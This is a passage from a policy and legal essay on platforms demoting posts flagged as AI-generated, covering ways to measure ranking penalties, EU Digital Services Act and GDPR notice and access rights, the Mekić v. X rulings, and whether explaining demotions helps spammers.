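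The experiment would also have to separate the platform's reaction from the readers', since a visible label can reduce a post's reach even if the platform doesn't penalize it. The evidence on how readers respond is mixed. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content, cites research in which engagement fell for labelled posts, while *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which labels showing only AI origin had little effect on people's intentions to engage. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a test on a representative sample of British adults, in which labels made text seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

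A third group of posts, with no machine-readable mark but a sentence telling readers that AI had helped with the text, could help distinguish readers' reactions from a ranking penalty. If these posts did as badly as posts with a visible label, readers' reactions would be the likely cause. If only the marked posts lost their audience, mainly among people who did not already follow the author, a ranking penalty would be much more likely.

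Platforms can run such tests far more easily than volunteers can. Twitter kept a randomly chosen group of users on an unranked feed, which let researchers estimate what its algorithm amplified. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes randomised trials in which the neighbourhood network Nextdoor hid offensive content. A platform that demotes AI content could withhold the penalty from a random 1% of flagged posts and measure the difference in reach.

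### Asking for the platform's own records

Researchers could answer most of the question without an experiment if they had the platform's logs. For each post, the logs would need to record which signal the software read, what category or score it produced, whether a penalty followed, and how often the platform showed the post to followers and to non-followers. Researchers could then count the demotions that began with a watermark or a detector score, and independently check a sample to estimate how many affected human-written posts.

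Access to the platform's AI-detection scores would also let outsiders estimate how many views the penalty takes away. If the platform penalises posts that score 0.80 or more, posts at 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly identical apart from the penalty, so the size of any sudden drop in views at 0.80 would show its effect.

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to request data from very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first, in force since 2023, covers publicly available data. The second, which could reach ranking logs, covers non-public data, including the data needed to assess what recommender systems do. Researchers apply through an online portal, and a national regulator decides whether they and their project qualify. The research must concern systemic risks, which include negative effects on fundamental rights, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making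 Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. A study of human authors who lose their audience because of false AI signals could plausibly qualify as research on freedom of expression.

The Digital Services Act's data-access rules cover Meta's platforms, LinkedIn, X and TikTok. The Commission added Reddit in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, so researchers could now request its moderation data too. The rules don't cover a small essay site with a few million readers, even if its detector works badly.

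The Commission adopted the detailed rules for access to non-public data in July 2025 and opened the portal that October. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) expected the first decisions in late February 2026 and warned that early requests would be slow. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that platforms have delayed or refused requests even for public data. It adds that researchers seeking non-public data must show that each item they request is necessary, which is hard when they do not know what the platform records, so they may ask for too little.

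None of these accounts describes anyone obtaining ranking logs through Article 40. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) proposes amending the law so that platforms' standard research tools must supply ranking information and internal labels. These data would help show whether a platform had classified a post as AI-made.

Access outside Article 40 has meanwhile worsened. X withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The British taskforce she worked for concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers. Galeazzi and colleagues had to rely on tweets that others had already collected.

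Researchers can make more specific data requests about AI penalties than about ranking in general, because Meta, LinkedIn and Snap have publicly announced their rules. They can name a rule and ask for the posts it affected, the signals that triggered it and the number of people who saw those posts. LinkedIn has calculated that views of posts it classified as slop fell by 40%, which suggests that it keeps at least some of these records.

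## Must a platform tell an author that a post was demoted?

In the European Union, a platform must tell an author when it demotes her post because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its rules. It does not have to tell her if the post ranks lower only because the platform's software predicted that readers would prefer other posts.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 3(t) of the DSA defines content moderation as activities, automated or not, that aim in particular to detect and address illegal content or content that violates a platform's terms. It covers measures that affect a post's visibility, such as demotion. Recital 55, in the law's explanatory preamble, adds that demotion can take place "in ranking or in recommender systems". The recital uses "shadow banning" only for secretly blocking someone from an online community. Leerssen (2023) notes in *An end to shadow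 banning?* that this narrow usage matters little legally, because the binding articles cover hidden demotions without using the phrase.

Article 14 requires a platform's terms to set out, in clear and unambiguous language, any restrictions it places on users' content, including its use of algorithms and human reviewers. The platform must apply these restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. An author could use this duty to challenge the choice of detector. Park and colleagues found that one free detector flagged 93% of human-written manuscripts, and a platform that demoted essays on such scores alone would struggle to show that it had acted diligently. Leerssen expects Article 14 to help more in appeals than in advance, since few users read the terms and no set of terms covers every case.

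Article 17 gives the author an individual right. When a hosting service restricts the visibility of her post because it considers the post illegal or incompatible with its terms, it must send her a statement of reasons. If a platform demoted the hospital essay under a rule against undisclosed AI text, a proper statement might look like this:

| What Article 17(3) requires | What the essayist might read |
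|---|---|
| The restriction, and where relevant its territory and duration | "Since 3 December we have not recommended your essay to people in the EU who don't follow you. This has no end date." |
| The facts and circumstances relied on | "A detector found an AI company's watermark in the text. Nobody reported the essay to us." |
| Any use of automated means | "Software found the mark and applied the restriction. No employee read the essay." |
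| The rule, and why the post breaks it | "Section 4 of our terms covers undisclosed AI writing. We took the mark to mean that AI wrote the essay." |
| The routes of redress | "You can complain to us, go to a certified dispute body or go to court." |

If the platform considered the essay illegal, it would have to cite the law instead of its terms.

The essayist could answer this notice point by point, starting with the mistaken inference in the fourth row. Article 17(4) requires the information to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, so that the author can seek redress effectively. It does not explicitly require the platform to name the provenance signal. But an author who doesn't know the signal cannot choose the right evidence, so a notice that omits it arguably does not meet this requirement.

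The duty to tell the author applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, provided the platform has the author's electronic contact details. It applies to hosting services of every size, including a small essay site.

Article 17 does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Leerssen reads this as a narrow exception for advertising spam, and finds it surprising that unwanted commercial bulk posts must also be deceptive to fall within it. A seller who posts hundreds of fake product reviews a day would get no notice, but a campaigner who floods a feed with generated political posts would still be entitled to one, because those posts are not commercial. The hospital essay falls well outside the exception, whether or not secrecy helps to stop spammers.

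The DSA requires much less for ordinary ranking. Under Article 27, online platforms, except small companies, must describe in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The description is the same for all users, so the essayist could learn from it that predicted interest matters more than recency, but not why her essay reached forty people. Leerssen warns that such descriptions could be too generic to help anyone. He suggests that platforms publish a log of changes, so that an author whose views suddenly fell without a notice could check whether the ranking had changed for everyone.

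The DSA also gives readers some control over ranking. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom demanded that Instagram and Facebook offer a feed that does not use profiling, the analysis of a person's behaviour to predict their interests. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) concerned an order that Meta respect its users' choice of feed. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026) reports that the group won again on appeal. An author may reach more of her followers if they choose a feed without profiling, but she gains no right to know how Meta has treated her post, and Meta could still apply an AI penalty in that feed.

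### Where ranking ends and demotion begins

A post is either online or removed, but every ranking places some posts below others, so it is hard to say what position a demoted post would otherwise have deserved. Some scholars doubt that the law can deal with this. Leerssen quotes Rachel Griffin's question, "[w]hat level of algorithmic visibility does anyone have a right to?", and Tarleton Gillespie's conclusion that platforms can hardly be transparent about reduced visibility.

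Leerssen is somewhat more optimistic because ranking software has separate parts. Facebook describes three main steps. The first collects several hundred candidate posts for a reader, and the second scores them by predicted engagement. The third, which Facebook calls integrity processes, checks for things like spam and borderline content and can lower the scores. Leerssen proposes treating the score from the second step as the baseline and any later reduction as a demotion. If the hospital essay scored 0.60 for a reader and a rule against AI text then lowered it to 0.45, the platform would know that it had demoted the essay. Calculating how many readers the essay lost as a result would be harder, but the platform does not need that number to send a notice.

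This test misses changes to how a platform calculates the first score. Facebook introduced emoji reactions such as "Angry" in 2016 and at first gave them more weight than a "Like". It later found that "Angry" reactions were associated with low-quality content and disinformation, and reduced their weight to zero. Posts that provoked anger lost reach, but no separate rule had lowered any post's score, so under Leerssen's test Facebook would not have owed anyone a notice. He warns that Article 17 could encourage platforms to move their most controversial measures into parts of the system that the law does not recognise as moderation.

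The duty in Article 17 also applies only if the platform restricted the post because it was illegal or incompatible with the platform's terms. A platform could therefore concede that it lowered a post's score in a separate step and still argue that the post broke no rule and was only unsuitable for recommendation.

That argument is weak where the platform has published a policy making certain posts ineligible. The DSA defines terms and conditions as all the clauses that govern a platform's relationship with its users, whatever the platform calls them. At least one platform also seems to have accepted that ineligibility calls for a statement of reasons, since the statements Kaushal and colleagues examined include millions about videos kept out of a For You feed.

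### Meta, LinkedIn and a watermark inside the ranking model

| Measure | Is it a demotion under Article 17? | What the platform owes the author |
|---|---|---|
| Meta stops recommending a realistic AI image without a label | Yes | An individual statement of reasons |
| LinkedIn shows a "generic" post mainly to the author's contacts | Probably, though LinkedIn could dispute it | An individual statement, if it is a demotion |
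| A ranking model uses a watermark as one input among many | Probably not | A general description of the main parameters, which may omit the watermark |

The question is easiest to answer for Meta, because Meta penalises particular posts for breaking a published rule. To comply with Article 17, the notice Meta has promised creators must also give the facts it relied on and disclose whether it used automated means. If the notice said only that Meta had detected AI content, a photographer with a genuine picture of a fire would have little to respond to.

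LinkedIn has more room to argue, because it can describe its classifier as a measure of quality. Ranking software has long favoured posts that interest readers. If the terms do not forbid dull writing, LinkedIn could say that a generic post breaks no rule.

The stronger argument is that LinkedIn must notify the author. The classifier recognises a category that LinkedIn's editors defined, and posts in that category lose most of their audience beyond the author's contacts. LinkedIn has also announced the demotion as a measure against a type of content. The demotion therefore looks much more like a restriction than a prediction that a particular reader will not be interested. LinkedIn's private message about reader flags would not satisfy Article 17, since it does not report the classifier's decision.

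The hardest case is a ranking model that uses a watermark to predict what readers will like. Suppose that, without the watermark, the model would estimate a 10% chance that a reader will open the hospital essay. The model has learned from past behaviour that a watermark lowers the odds of opening a post by a third, so its estimate falls to 6.9%. A separate rule that cut the score by 31% after the prediction would leave the essay in the same place in the feed, but only that rule is a demotion under Leerssen's test.

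An author might still have an argument if the platform made the watermark an input to its ranking model to push AI writing down. The DSA defines content moderation by the aim of an activity and doesn't mention the stage of the software at which it happens. The measure arguably meets that definition if the platform's terms discourage AI text and its engineers added the input to enforce them, but it probably doesn't if they added it because it improved predictions. Evidence of their reason might exist only in design documents and internal messages, which a regulator could demand but an author would never see.

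Article 27 would help her only if the watermark was among the model's main parameters. A large ranking model may use thousands of inputs, and a platform could truthfully leave one off its list of main parameters if it matters little on average, even if it greatly affected how her essay ranked.

### Danny Mekić's case against X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD candidate with more than 20,000 followers on X, paid $9.68 a month for a premium account. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link to a news report about criticism of an EU proposal against child sexual abuse material. He wrote that the chats of hundreds of millions of people would be scanned to catch a relatively small number of criminals. X's software restricted his whole account in response to the post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography.

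X did not tell him, and he found out two days later, when other users said they could not find him. X later admitted that it had stopped suggesting his name to people who tried to mention him, left his posts out of search results, and stopped showing them in the timelines of people who did not follow him. Meta, LinkedIn and Snapchat now apply essentially the last of these restrictions to AI content, so the case is closer to the essayist's than accounts of a "search ban" suggest.

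Mekić wrote to X on 13 and 15 October and received a standard reply that a specialist might respond "in select cases". On 16 October X reviewed the restriction, found it unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. In November it emailed him about its automated checks but did not confirm that they had affected his account. X's lawyers did not identify the post that had triggered the restriction until January 2024, after he had gone to court.

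He brought two cases without a lawyer. The first used the European small claims procedure, a simplified process for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, decided it on 5 July. X argued that the case was too complex for the procedure and that an adverse ruling would cost it far more than €5,000. The court replied that only the value of his claim counted, since otherwise hardly anyone could bring a small claim against a large company.

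X also argued that Article 17 covers only restrictions on specific posts, whereas it had restricted an account. The court held that reducing the visibility of a whole account includes reducing the visibility of its posts. It also found that the October email did not disclose the restriction, let alone the reason for it. The November email, which X could not prove he had received, was in any case far too general. The January letter identified the post but not the extent of the restriction or the routes of redress.

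X finally argued that it handles too many posts to be reasonably expected to send such notices. The court answered that the DSA places additional duties on the largest platforms because of their size. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, agrees that Article 17 contains no general proportionality test, although he can imagine courts one day exempting trivial measures. LinkedIn or Meta would face the same difficulty if it argued that it demotes too many AI posts to notify every author.

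The court nevertheless refused to formally declare that X had breached Article 17. Mekić had learned the reasons during the proceedings and had not alleged any damage from the missing notice, so he no longer had a legal interest in a declaration. For the same reason, the court did not order X to send him a statement of reasons. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, says the court declared a breach of Article 17, but the court found the breach only in its reasoning. The outcome gives platforms a poor incentive, because X kept silent until Mekić sued and its late explanation then protected it from an order.

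He had more success with contract law. X relied on terms that let it suspend paid services at any time and for any reason. The court found these terms unfair under the EU directive on consumer contracts and declared that X had breached its contract with him. It awarded him $1.87, which matches six days of his monthly subscription. The court based the award on the breach of contract, although Leerssen called it the first damages award under the DSA. An author with a free account would have no subscription fees to recover, and the court did not put a value on a lost audience.

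X also had to give Mekić a working point of contact, which Article 12 of the DSA requires, or pay €100 a day up to €100,000. The court found that a help page with an email address did not meet this requirement.

van de Kerkhof and Goanta (2024), in *Shadowbanned on X*, suggest that a complaint to the national regulator might suit such cases better than a small claim, because the regulator can order changes that help every user. They also acknowledge that poor communication from a platform can prevent users from seeking redress at all. Mekić knew to complain only because other users had noticed that he was missing, which is unlikely to happen when a platform merely stops recommending an essay.

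Large organisations have trouble getting explanations too. Waag Futurelab's *What's beyond the ban?* reports that Bits of Freedom, the campaign group Repro Uncensored and several affected organisations, including the Dutch gay rights group COC Nederland, sent Meta a formal demand in May 2026 after Meta blocked accounts. They wanted to know which rule each organisation had broken and whether a person or a machine had made the decision. Article 17 already requires platforms to give this information.

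### What data protection law adds

Mekić's second case relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets a person obtain a copy of the data a company holds about her and information about how it uses them. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company makes such decisions, Article 15 also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved and the expected consequences.

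Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) ruled on this case on 4 July, the day before the DSA ruling. X argued that its restriction was not an automated decision because people had set the detection system's parameters. The court rejected this because no person had been involved in deciding to restrict Mekić. In its view, a decision has human involvement only if someone with authority to change it reviews it and considers all the relevant data. An employee who approves every classifier result without reading the posts would not meet that standard.

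The court also found that the restriction affected Mekić significantly. He used his account professionally, and the lost reach affected his work. An association with child abuse could have had further consequences, including difficulty entering the United States. X should therefore have told him about the decision at the time, without waiting for him to ask. The court accepted that the GDPR allows X to restrict an account while it investigates a suspicion, and faulted X only for withholding information.

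This part of the ruling may not help every author of a demoted AI post. A freelance journalist who finds commissions through LinkedIn could argue that losing her audience there affects her livelihood. The hospital essayist has a weaker case, since she does not earn her living by writing and nobody has associated her with a crime. She could point out that the penalty kept her out of a local debate before a council vote, but it is uncertain whether a court would consider that similarly significant.

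The ordinary Article 15 right of access does not depend on such effects. The EU Court of Justice interprets personal data broadly, and in *Nowak* (2017), which the Amsterdam court cited, it held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. A platform's record that an author's essay scored 0.83 for AI origin is a similar assessment of her work, so she can probably request it.

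An author can also use the right of access without settling whether a ranking choice counts as a demotion. If a platform stores "watermark: yes" beside her essay and uses it only as an input to the ranking model, it may owe her no notice under the DSA, but it would still have to disclose the entry if she asked for her data. She would then know which signal to investigate, though not how many readers she lost because of it.

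Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice strengthen the right to an explanation. One, from December 2023, concerned the credit scores that the German company SCHUFA supplies to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to make a contract. By analogy, a company that sells AI-detection scores to a platform could have duties of its own, even though the platform applies the penalty, if the platform demotes posts largely on the basis of those scores and the effects on the author are serious enough.

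In February 2025 the court ruled in favour of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Providing an algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. An author could benefit from being told, for example, that her essay scored 0.83, that the penalty began at 0.80 and that the score came from style alone. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

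The Amsterdam court had already rejected X's general claim of trade secrecy, though it said Mekić had no right to the algorithm itself. It ordered X to give him access to his data, including reputation scores, account labels and the records in Guano, an internal system that logs actions taken on an account. X had a month to comply, after which it would owe €4,000 a day. The court refused his request for data about blacklists because he had not shown that he was on one.

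### The appeal judgment of April 2026

X appealed against the data protection ruling. Universiteit Leiden (2025) reported in March that X and Mekić were facing each other again over access to his data. X had meanwhile released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out. Mekić could keep going because he was a postgraduate with time and legal knowledge, but few authors would do so over one essay.

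The appeal court ruled on 14 April 2026. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the judges read the unredacted notes and assessed X's objections part by part. X had argued that showing its moderation labels would help people get around its systems, but it could not explain why showing these labels to this user would do so. The judges reached a similar conclusion about the spam filter's labels, some of which were out of date, and the advertising system's labels, which indicated only a level of reliability.

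The judges allowed X to withhold employees' names, which Mekić did not want, and the exact times of automated actions. They accepted that bot operators could learn from those times how quickly X's systems respond, and they considered the date of each action enough for Mekić's purposes.

The same reasoning could help an author who asks whether a platform has labelled her essay as AI-made. Telling her about that one label reveals very little about how the classifier works. A platform would have a better argument for withholding the full list of stylistic patterns it looks for.

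The ruling may have little effect beyond this case. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (van Bruggen, 2026), a reply to questions in the Dutch parliament, the state secretary for justice described it as an application of Article 15 rather than a new interpretation. But she concluded that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. X had to comply immediately, but she added that Mekić would have to enforce the ruling himself if X did not.

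The judgment came two and a half years after the restriction, which had lasted less than a week. Mekić had also asked the Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets, to act against X, and it refused in March 2025. The members of parliament who questioned van Bruggen said it refused partly because the civil case was under way. She confirmed that a pending case can weigh against such a request, so an author who goes to court first may find it harder to get the regulator's help.

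Leerssen's commentary on this area deserves attention but is not entirely detached, because he co-wrote an expert opinion for the appeal with Irion and Metikos. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG* covers the right of access and trade secrets.

A Belgian case suggests that data protection claims can also be worth more than $1.87. Leerssen reports that a court awarded Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, €27,279.03 against Meta for wrongful and undisclosed restrictions on his visibility. The court relied on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because the events predated the DSA. But a politician's reach is unusually valuable, so the award is a poor guide to what the essayist could expect.

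These rights may become narrower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. X raised a similar objection in 2024, arguing that Mekić was a journalist and researcher who might write about its systems. The Amsterdam court dismissed it because he had a right to see his data and X had not shown that he was abusing it. The proposed wording would give platforms more scope to object when an author wants her data mainly to prepare an appeal.

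### Do search engines owe a demoted website a notice?

If the essayist published on her own website and Google ranked it lower for seeming AI-generated, she would probably have no right to a statement of reasons. Article 17 protects people who provide information to a hosting service, but a search engine usually finds websites by itself. The DSA treats search engines as intermediary services, so Article 14's duty to publish restrictions and apply them fairly can still cover them. Under the DSA's preamble, though, owners of indexed websites do not count as active users of a search engine, which makes it harder to argue that they are owed individual notices.

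Google voluntarily notifies site owners about some penalties. If an employee decides that a site breaks its spam policies, the owner can see this "manual action" in Search Console, its free tool for site owners, and request a review. Google sends no such notice when its automated ranking systems lower a site. An author whose site lost its visitors after a general ranking update therefore has the same problem as the essayist with forty readers.

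The EU's platform-to-business regulation (Regulation 2019/1150) requires search engines to publish a description of the main parameters that determine ranking. If a search engine lowers or removes a business website because of a third party's complaint, the owner may inspect the complaint. Search engines do not have to give a statement of reasons, but online marketplaces and other intermediation services must give one when they restrict a business user's offers, and the regulation's preamble counts demotion as a restriction. The essayist's website would not qualify unless she used it to offer goods or services to consumers.

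Leerssen finds that the DSA covers most of the cases of hidden demotion that this regulation covers, and protects more people. The regulation also has broader exceptions. For example, it allows platforms to withhold reasons from businesses that have repeatedly broken their terms. In the same package of November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation because newer laws largely overlap with it. A novelist who sells books through a social network would lose little, since she could still rely on the DSA. Repeal would matter more to a business that depends on search traffic, because it would lose its specific right to a description of the ranking parameters.

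### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

British law gives users a right to complain about automated demotion but no matching right to be told about it. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services must accept complaints from users whose posts automated detection has removed or given lower priority, if the user believes that the service used the technology in a way its terms did not allow. An author can therefore use this right only if she already suspects that her post was demoted. She could also use her right of access under British data protection law to ask for the labels attached to her essay.

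The United States has no general federal law that requires platforms to explain a demotion. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from many lawsuits over their moderation decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to include in a curated feed and how to arrange them. A 2021 Florida law prohibited large platforms from shadowbanning users without notifying them. A federal appeals court blocked the law's requirement for detailed individual explanations as too burdensome, and in 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back for further analysis. An American author therefore depends mostly on what the platform promises in its terms.

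China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, regulate labels rather than ranking. They require platforms to check files for hidden marks and show readers one of three notices. If the metadata show that AI generated the content, the notice must state this as a fact. If there is no such mark but the user has declared AI use, the notice says that AI may have generated the content. If the platform has only detected other traces of AI, the notice says that the content is suspected to be AI-generated.

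The label's wording gives an author a clue about which signal the platform relied on. If she pasted her own essay into a posting box, declared nothing, and saw it labelled as suspected AI content, she would know that the platform had relied on its own detection. The labelling rules do not require the platform to tell her whether it also showed the essay to fewer people.

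## Would explaining demotions help spammers?

Explaining demotions would help spammers somewhat, but how much depends on what the platform discloses. If it tells an author that it demoted her post, under which rule and because of which kind of signal, it reveals little that a determined spammer could not work out, whereas exact scores reveal much more. The evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have published a test comparing spam demotion with and without notice.

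### The case for secrecy

Shadowbans began as a defence against trolls, people who post to provoke others. A troll who is openly banned opens a new account. If he thinks his posts are visible but nobody is responding, he may get bored and leave. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling*, a response to the Amsterdam judgment in Danny Mekić's favour, argues that sending the troll a statement of reasons invites him to yell at the platform. It adds that shadowbanning works only while the troll is unaware of it, so a law that requires notice effectively bans it.

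Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla had made a more technical case in 2011. *Facebook Immune System* described spam and phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords) as a cycle. The attacker does damage until the platform detects him and responds. He is then stuck until he notices the response and changes his method. Facebook tried to keep attackers stuck for longer by hiding its response. For example, a suspected phisher could still see his own messages, but the recipients could not. Attackers who did notice adapted. When Facebook filtered messages with predictable subject lines, they added punctuation, HTML tags and images.

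AI makes this kind of adaptation easier. Suppose someone floods a feed with generated posts against a wind farm. The DSA's exception for deceptive commercial spam would not cover these posts. He publishes twenty versions of a post and receives notices that fourteen were demoted. He keeps the other six and asks the model for a hundred more like them. Without the notices, he might have continued posting all twenty.

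Explanations also cost money. The federal appeals court that blocked Florida's disclosure rules thought it unduly burdensome for platforms to explain "millions of [decisions] per day", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Each notice may prompt a reply that someone has to read.

Finally, demotion is milder than removal because the post stays online. Platforms use it for posts that come close to breaking a rule. If every demotion led to a dispute with the author, a platform might remove such posts instead.

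### Spammers can measure what authors cannot

Techdirt's argument is about hiding a troll's posts from everyone, and Techdirt complains that people now use "shadowbanning" for ordinary downranking. The argument applies poorly to the penalties that Meta, LinkedIn and Snapchat have announced, because a troll's followers or contacts could still give him the attention he wants.

Secrecy also hides these penalties better from honest authors than from spammers. Someone who posts in bulk can compare how many views different versions get. Under the formula used earlier for experiments on reach, about 12 posts in each group would be enough to detect a penalty that removes 90% of a post's views, even if views vary as widely as they do on X. The wind farm campaigner, with 300 posts a day, could run that test in a morning, while the woman with the hospital essay would need two years at one essay a month.

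He would need far more posts to detect a mild penalty. For a 20% loss, the same formula gives about 1,260 posts in each group, which would take him more than a week. Secrecy therefore hides slight demotions best and severe ones poorly, and the severe ones deprive honest authors of most of their audience. Secrecy still has some value, since with a notice he would need only one post to find out.

Reddit designed its shadowban to make spam bots useless, so that spam rings would not notice and turn to more complex methods, as The Next Web (2015) reported. But anyone could detect a shadowban by opening the account's profile page while logged out, as Search Engine Journal explained, and a spammer could write a program to do this after every post. The shadowban was also Reddit's only way to ban a whole account, so administrators used it on people who were not spammers, according to TechRaptor.

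In November 2015 Reddit replaced shadowbans with suspensions, which users are told about, for what it called "the vast majority of real humans", but kept shadowbans for spam. It has since put more effort into telling people and bots apart. In March 2026 it announced labels for permitted bots, more spam removal and selective checks that an account belongs to a human (PPC Land, 2026).

The argument that explanations burden platforms is weaker for short automated notices than for detailed explanations. Over twelve weeks in 2023, Meta warned users that more than 100 million posts might break its rules. It sent these warnings before taking any action, and users deleted the post more than 20% of the time. A platform that demotes posts by software already has a record of which rule it applied, so it can fill in a template. In the Florida case, the Knight First Amendment Institute (2023), a free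 speech group at Columbia University, argued that Florida's duty to explain individual decisions was unconstitutional because it required a thorough rationale for each one, but that the corresponding duty in Texas, which required little more than the reason, was not.

Telling an author about a demotion does not make it less mild, because she loses no more readers by knowing about it. A platform in the EU could not avoid giving notice by removing the post instead, because Article 17 of the DSA requires a statement of reasons for removals too. Leerssen points out that secrecy reverses the usual principle of proportionality, since platforms handle the most doubtful cases least transparently.

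He also warns that platforms have a motive to exaggerate the danger from spammers, because hidden demotions spare them criticism. When YouTube began showing creators in 2018 which of their videos had lost advertising income, many complained of inconsistency and discrimination, and some moved to other platforms. A company might want to avoid that reaction even if disclosure didn't help spammers.

### What happens when a platform hides posts silently

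The best evidence on whether notice changes behaviour comes from Facebook. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) covers 412 million comments that American adults posted between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment, so readers saw it only if they chose to display all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the person who wrote it. The researchers compared what commenters did after posting comments that scored just above and just below each threshold. The same method could measure an AI penalty from a platform's logs.

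Deleting a first-time offender's comment lowered the number of their further comments hidden or deleted in the following week by about 0.12 on average. That is roughly half the average of 0.23 for users just below the deletion threshold. First-time offenders whose comments were deleted also commented less at first but gradually returned to their usual rate, while the reduction in rule-breaking lasted for at least four weeks. Hiding comments had no significant effect on commenting or rule-breaking.

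The warning may not explain the difference, because deletion is also a harsher measure than hiding. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, other participants broke the rules less after a deletion, even though Facebook had sent them no warning. Deleting a comment therefore reduces some rule-breaking without any notice, perhaps because nobody can reply to it. The study also measured the effects of hiding and deletion at different scores, and hiding might have had more effect on more extreme comments.

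*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, published in July 2026, aimed to extend the finding about hiding. The neighbourhood network Nextdoor provided the data from two randomised trials with 100,000 users each.

| | First trial (2022) | Second trial (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|
| What Nextdoor hid | Comments that a member had reported and a model expected moderators to remove | Posts and comments that Google's Perspective software scored 0.70 or higher for toxicity |
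| When it acted | After a report | Almost immediately after posting |
| Countries | United States | United States, Canada, Britain, Australia |
| Fall in views of offensive content | 12% (comments) | 95% (posts), about 70% (comments) |

The first trial had little effect on what people saw, because many had read a comment before anyone reported it. The second removed nearly all offensive posts from the feeds of half the participants. They still visited Nextdoor, read and wrote as much as the others, and did not write significantly fewer offensive posts or comments. The only other significant change was a slight fall in the average toxicity of the comments they read.

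The paper attributes the lack of change to the filter's secrecy, and suggests that platforms should inform authors whose content they hide. Its design doesn't really test this, because Nextdoor randomised readers. Half the participants saw a filtered feed, which hid offensive posts by authors in both groups. The trials show that people don't behave differently when they see less offensive content, but not how authors respond when a platform quietly hides their posts.

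Offensive comments were also rare, averaging 0.002 per participant in the second trial. By the researchers' estimate of the smallest effect they could detect, the trial could have missed a fall of nearly half.

Both studies concern people who lose their temper or use abusive language, and a warning is unlikely to embarrass someone who runs hundreds of accounts. Neither study included AI-written spam, so neither can show whether notice or silence deters it. Silent filtering can still be useful against spam because its purpose is to keep posts away from readers, which it did very well in the second Nextdoor trial.

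The studies are more relevant to the many ordinary people whom a platform has caught by mistake or for a first offence. Bickert (2023), in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, reported that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. The figure has no comparison group, so some of these users might have behaved just as well without an explanation.

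Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) describes an exercise that lets first-time offenders clear their record. Of the Facebook users who filled in its survey, nearly half said they had not known the rule and over 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post. People have an obvious reason to give such answers, but the answers seem unlikely to come from professional spammers. Stein and colleagues favoured hiding Facebook's responses from attackers, but recommended making them visible to real users who annoyed strangers with friend requests. Educating these users had substantially improved their behaviour.

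### How much to disclose

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others.

| What the platform tells the author | Value to an honest author | Value to an evader |
|---|---|---|
| That it demoted the post | High: she cannot contest a demotion she doesn't know about | Low for a severe penalty, higher for a slight one |
| Which rule it applied | High: she knows what to argue | Low: the rules should already be public |
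| Which kind of signal it relied on | High: she knows what evidence to collect | Low to moderate: he knows which signal to avoid |
| The score and the threshold | Moderate: she learns whether the case was close | High: he can see whether each rewrite is working |

In September 2023, X showed what the first two could look like. In a mock-up reported by Fortune (2023), X told users that it had added a label to their account "which may impact its reach". A linked page named the category, sensitive media, and listed places where the account might no longer appear, such as the For You timeline and search results. An honest photographer would learn from this that X had misclassified her pictures and could start to object, while a spammer would learn that he had been caught but not how.

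A general description is much less useful to an individual author. X's *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* explains that X considers how often people block or mute an account, among many other signals, but an author can't learn from it whether those signals affected her own posts.

Scores are the most useful information for an evader. If the wind farm campaigner learns only that a post failed, he must guess what to change. If he learns that it scored 0.83 and the penalty starts at 0.80, he knows he nearly succeeded, and he can have a program change one sentence at a time and keep every change that lowers the score. The essayist would also like to know her case was close, but she mainly needs her reviewer to know. A platform could leave the score out of the notice and give it to the reviewer.

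She could still ask for the score under her GDPR right of access. The company normally has a month to reply, which is tolerable for someone preparing a complaint but far too slow for a spammer testing variations.

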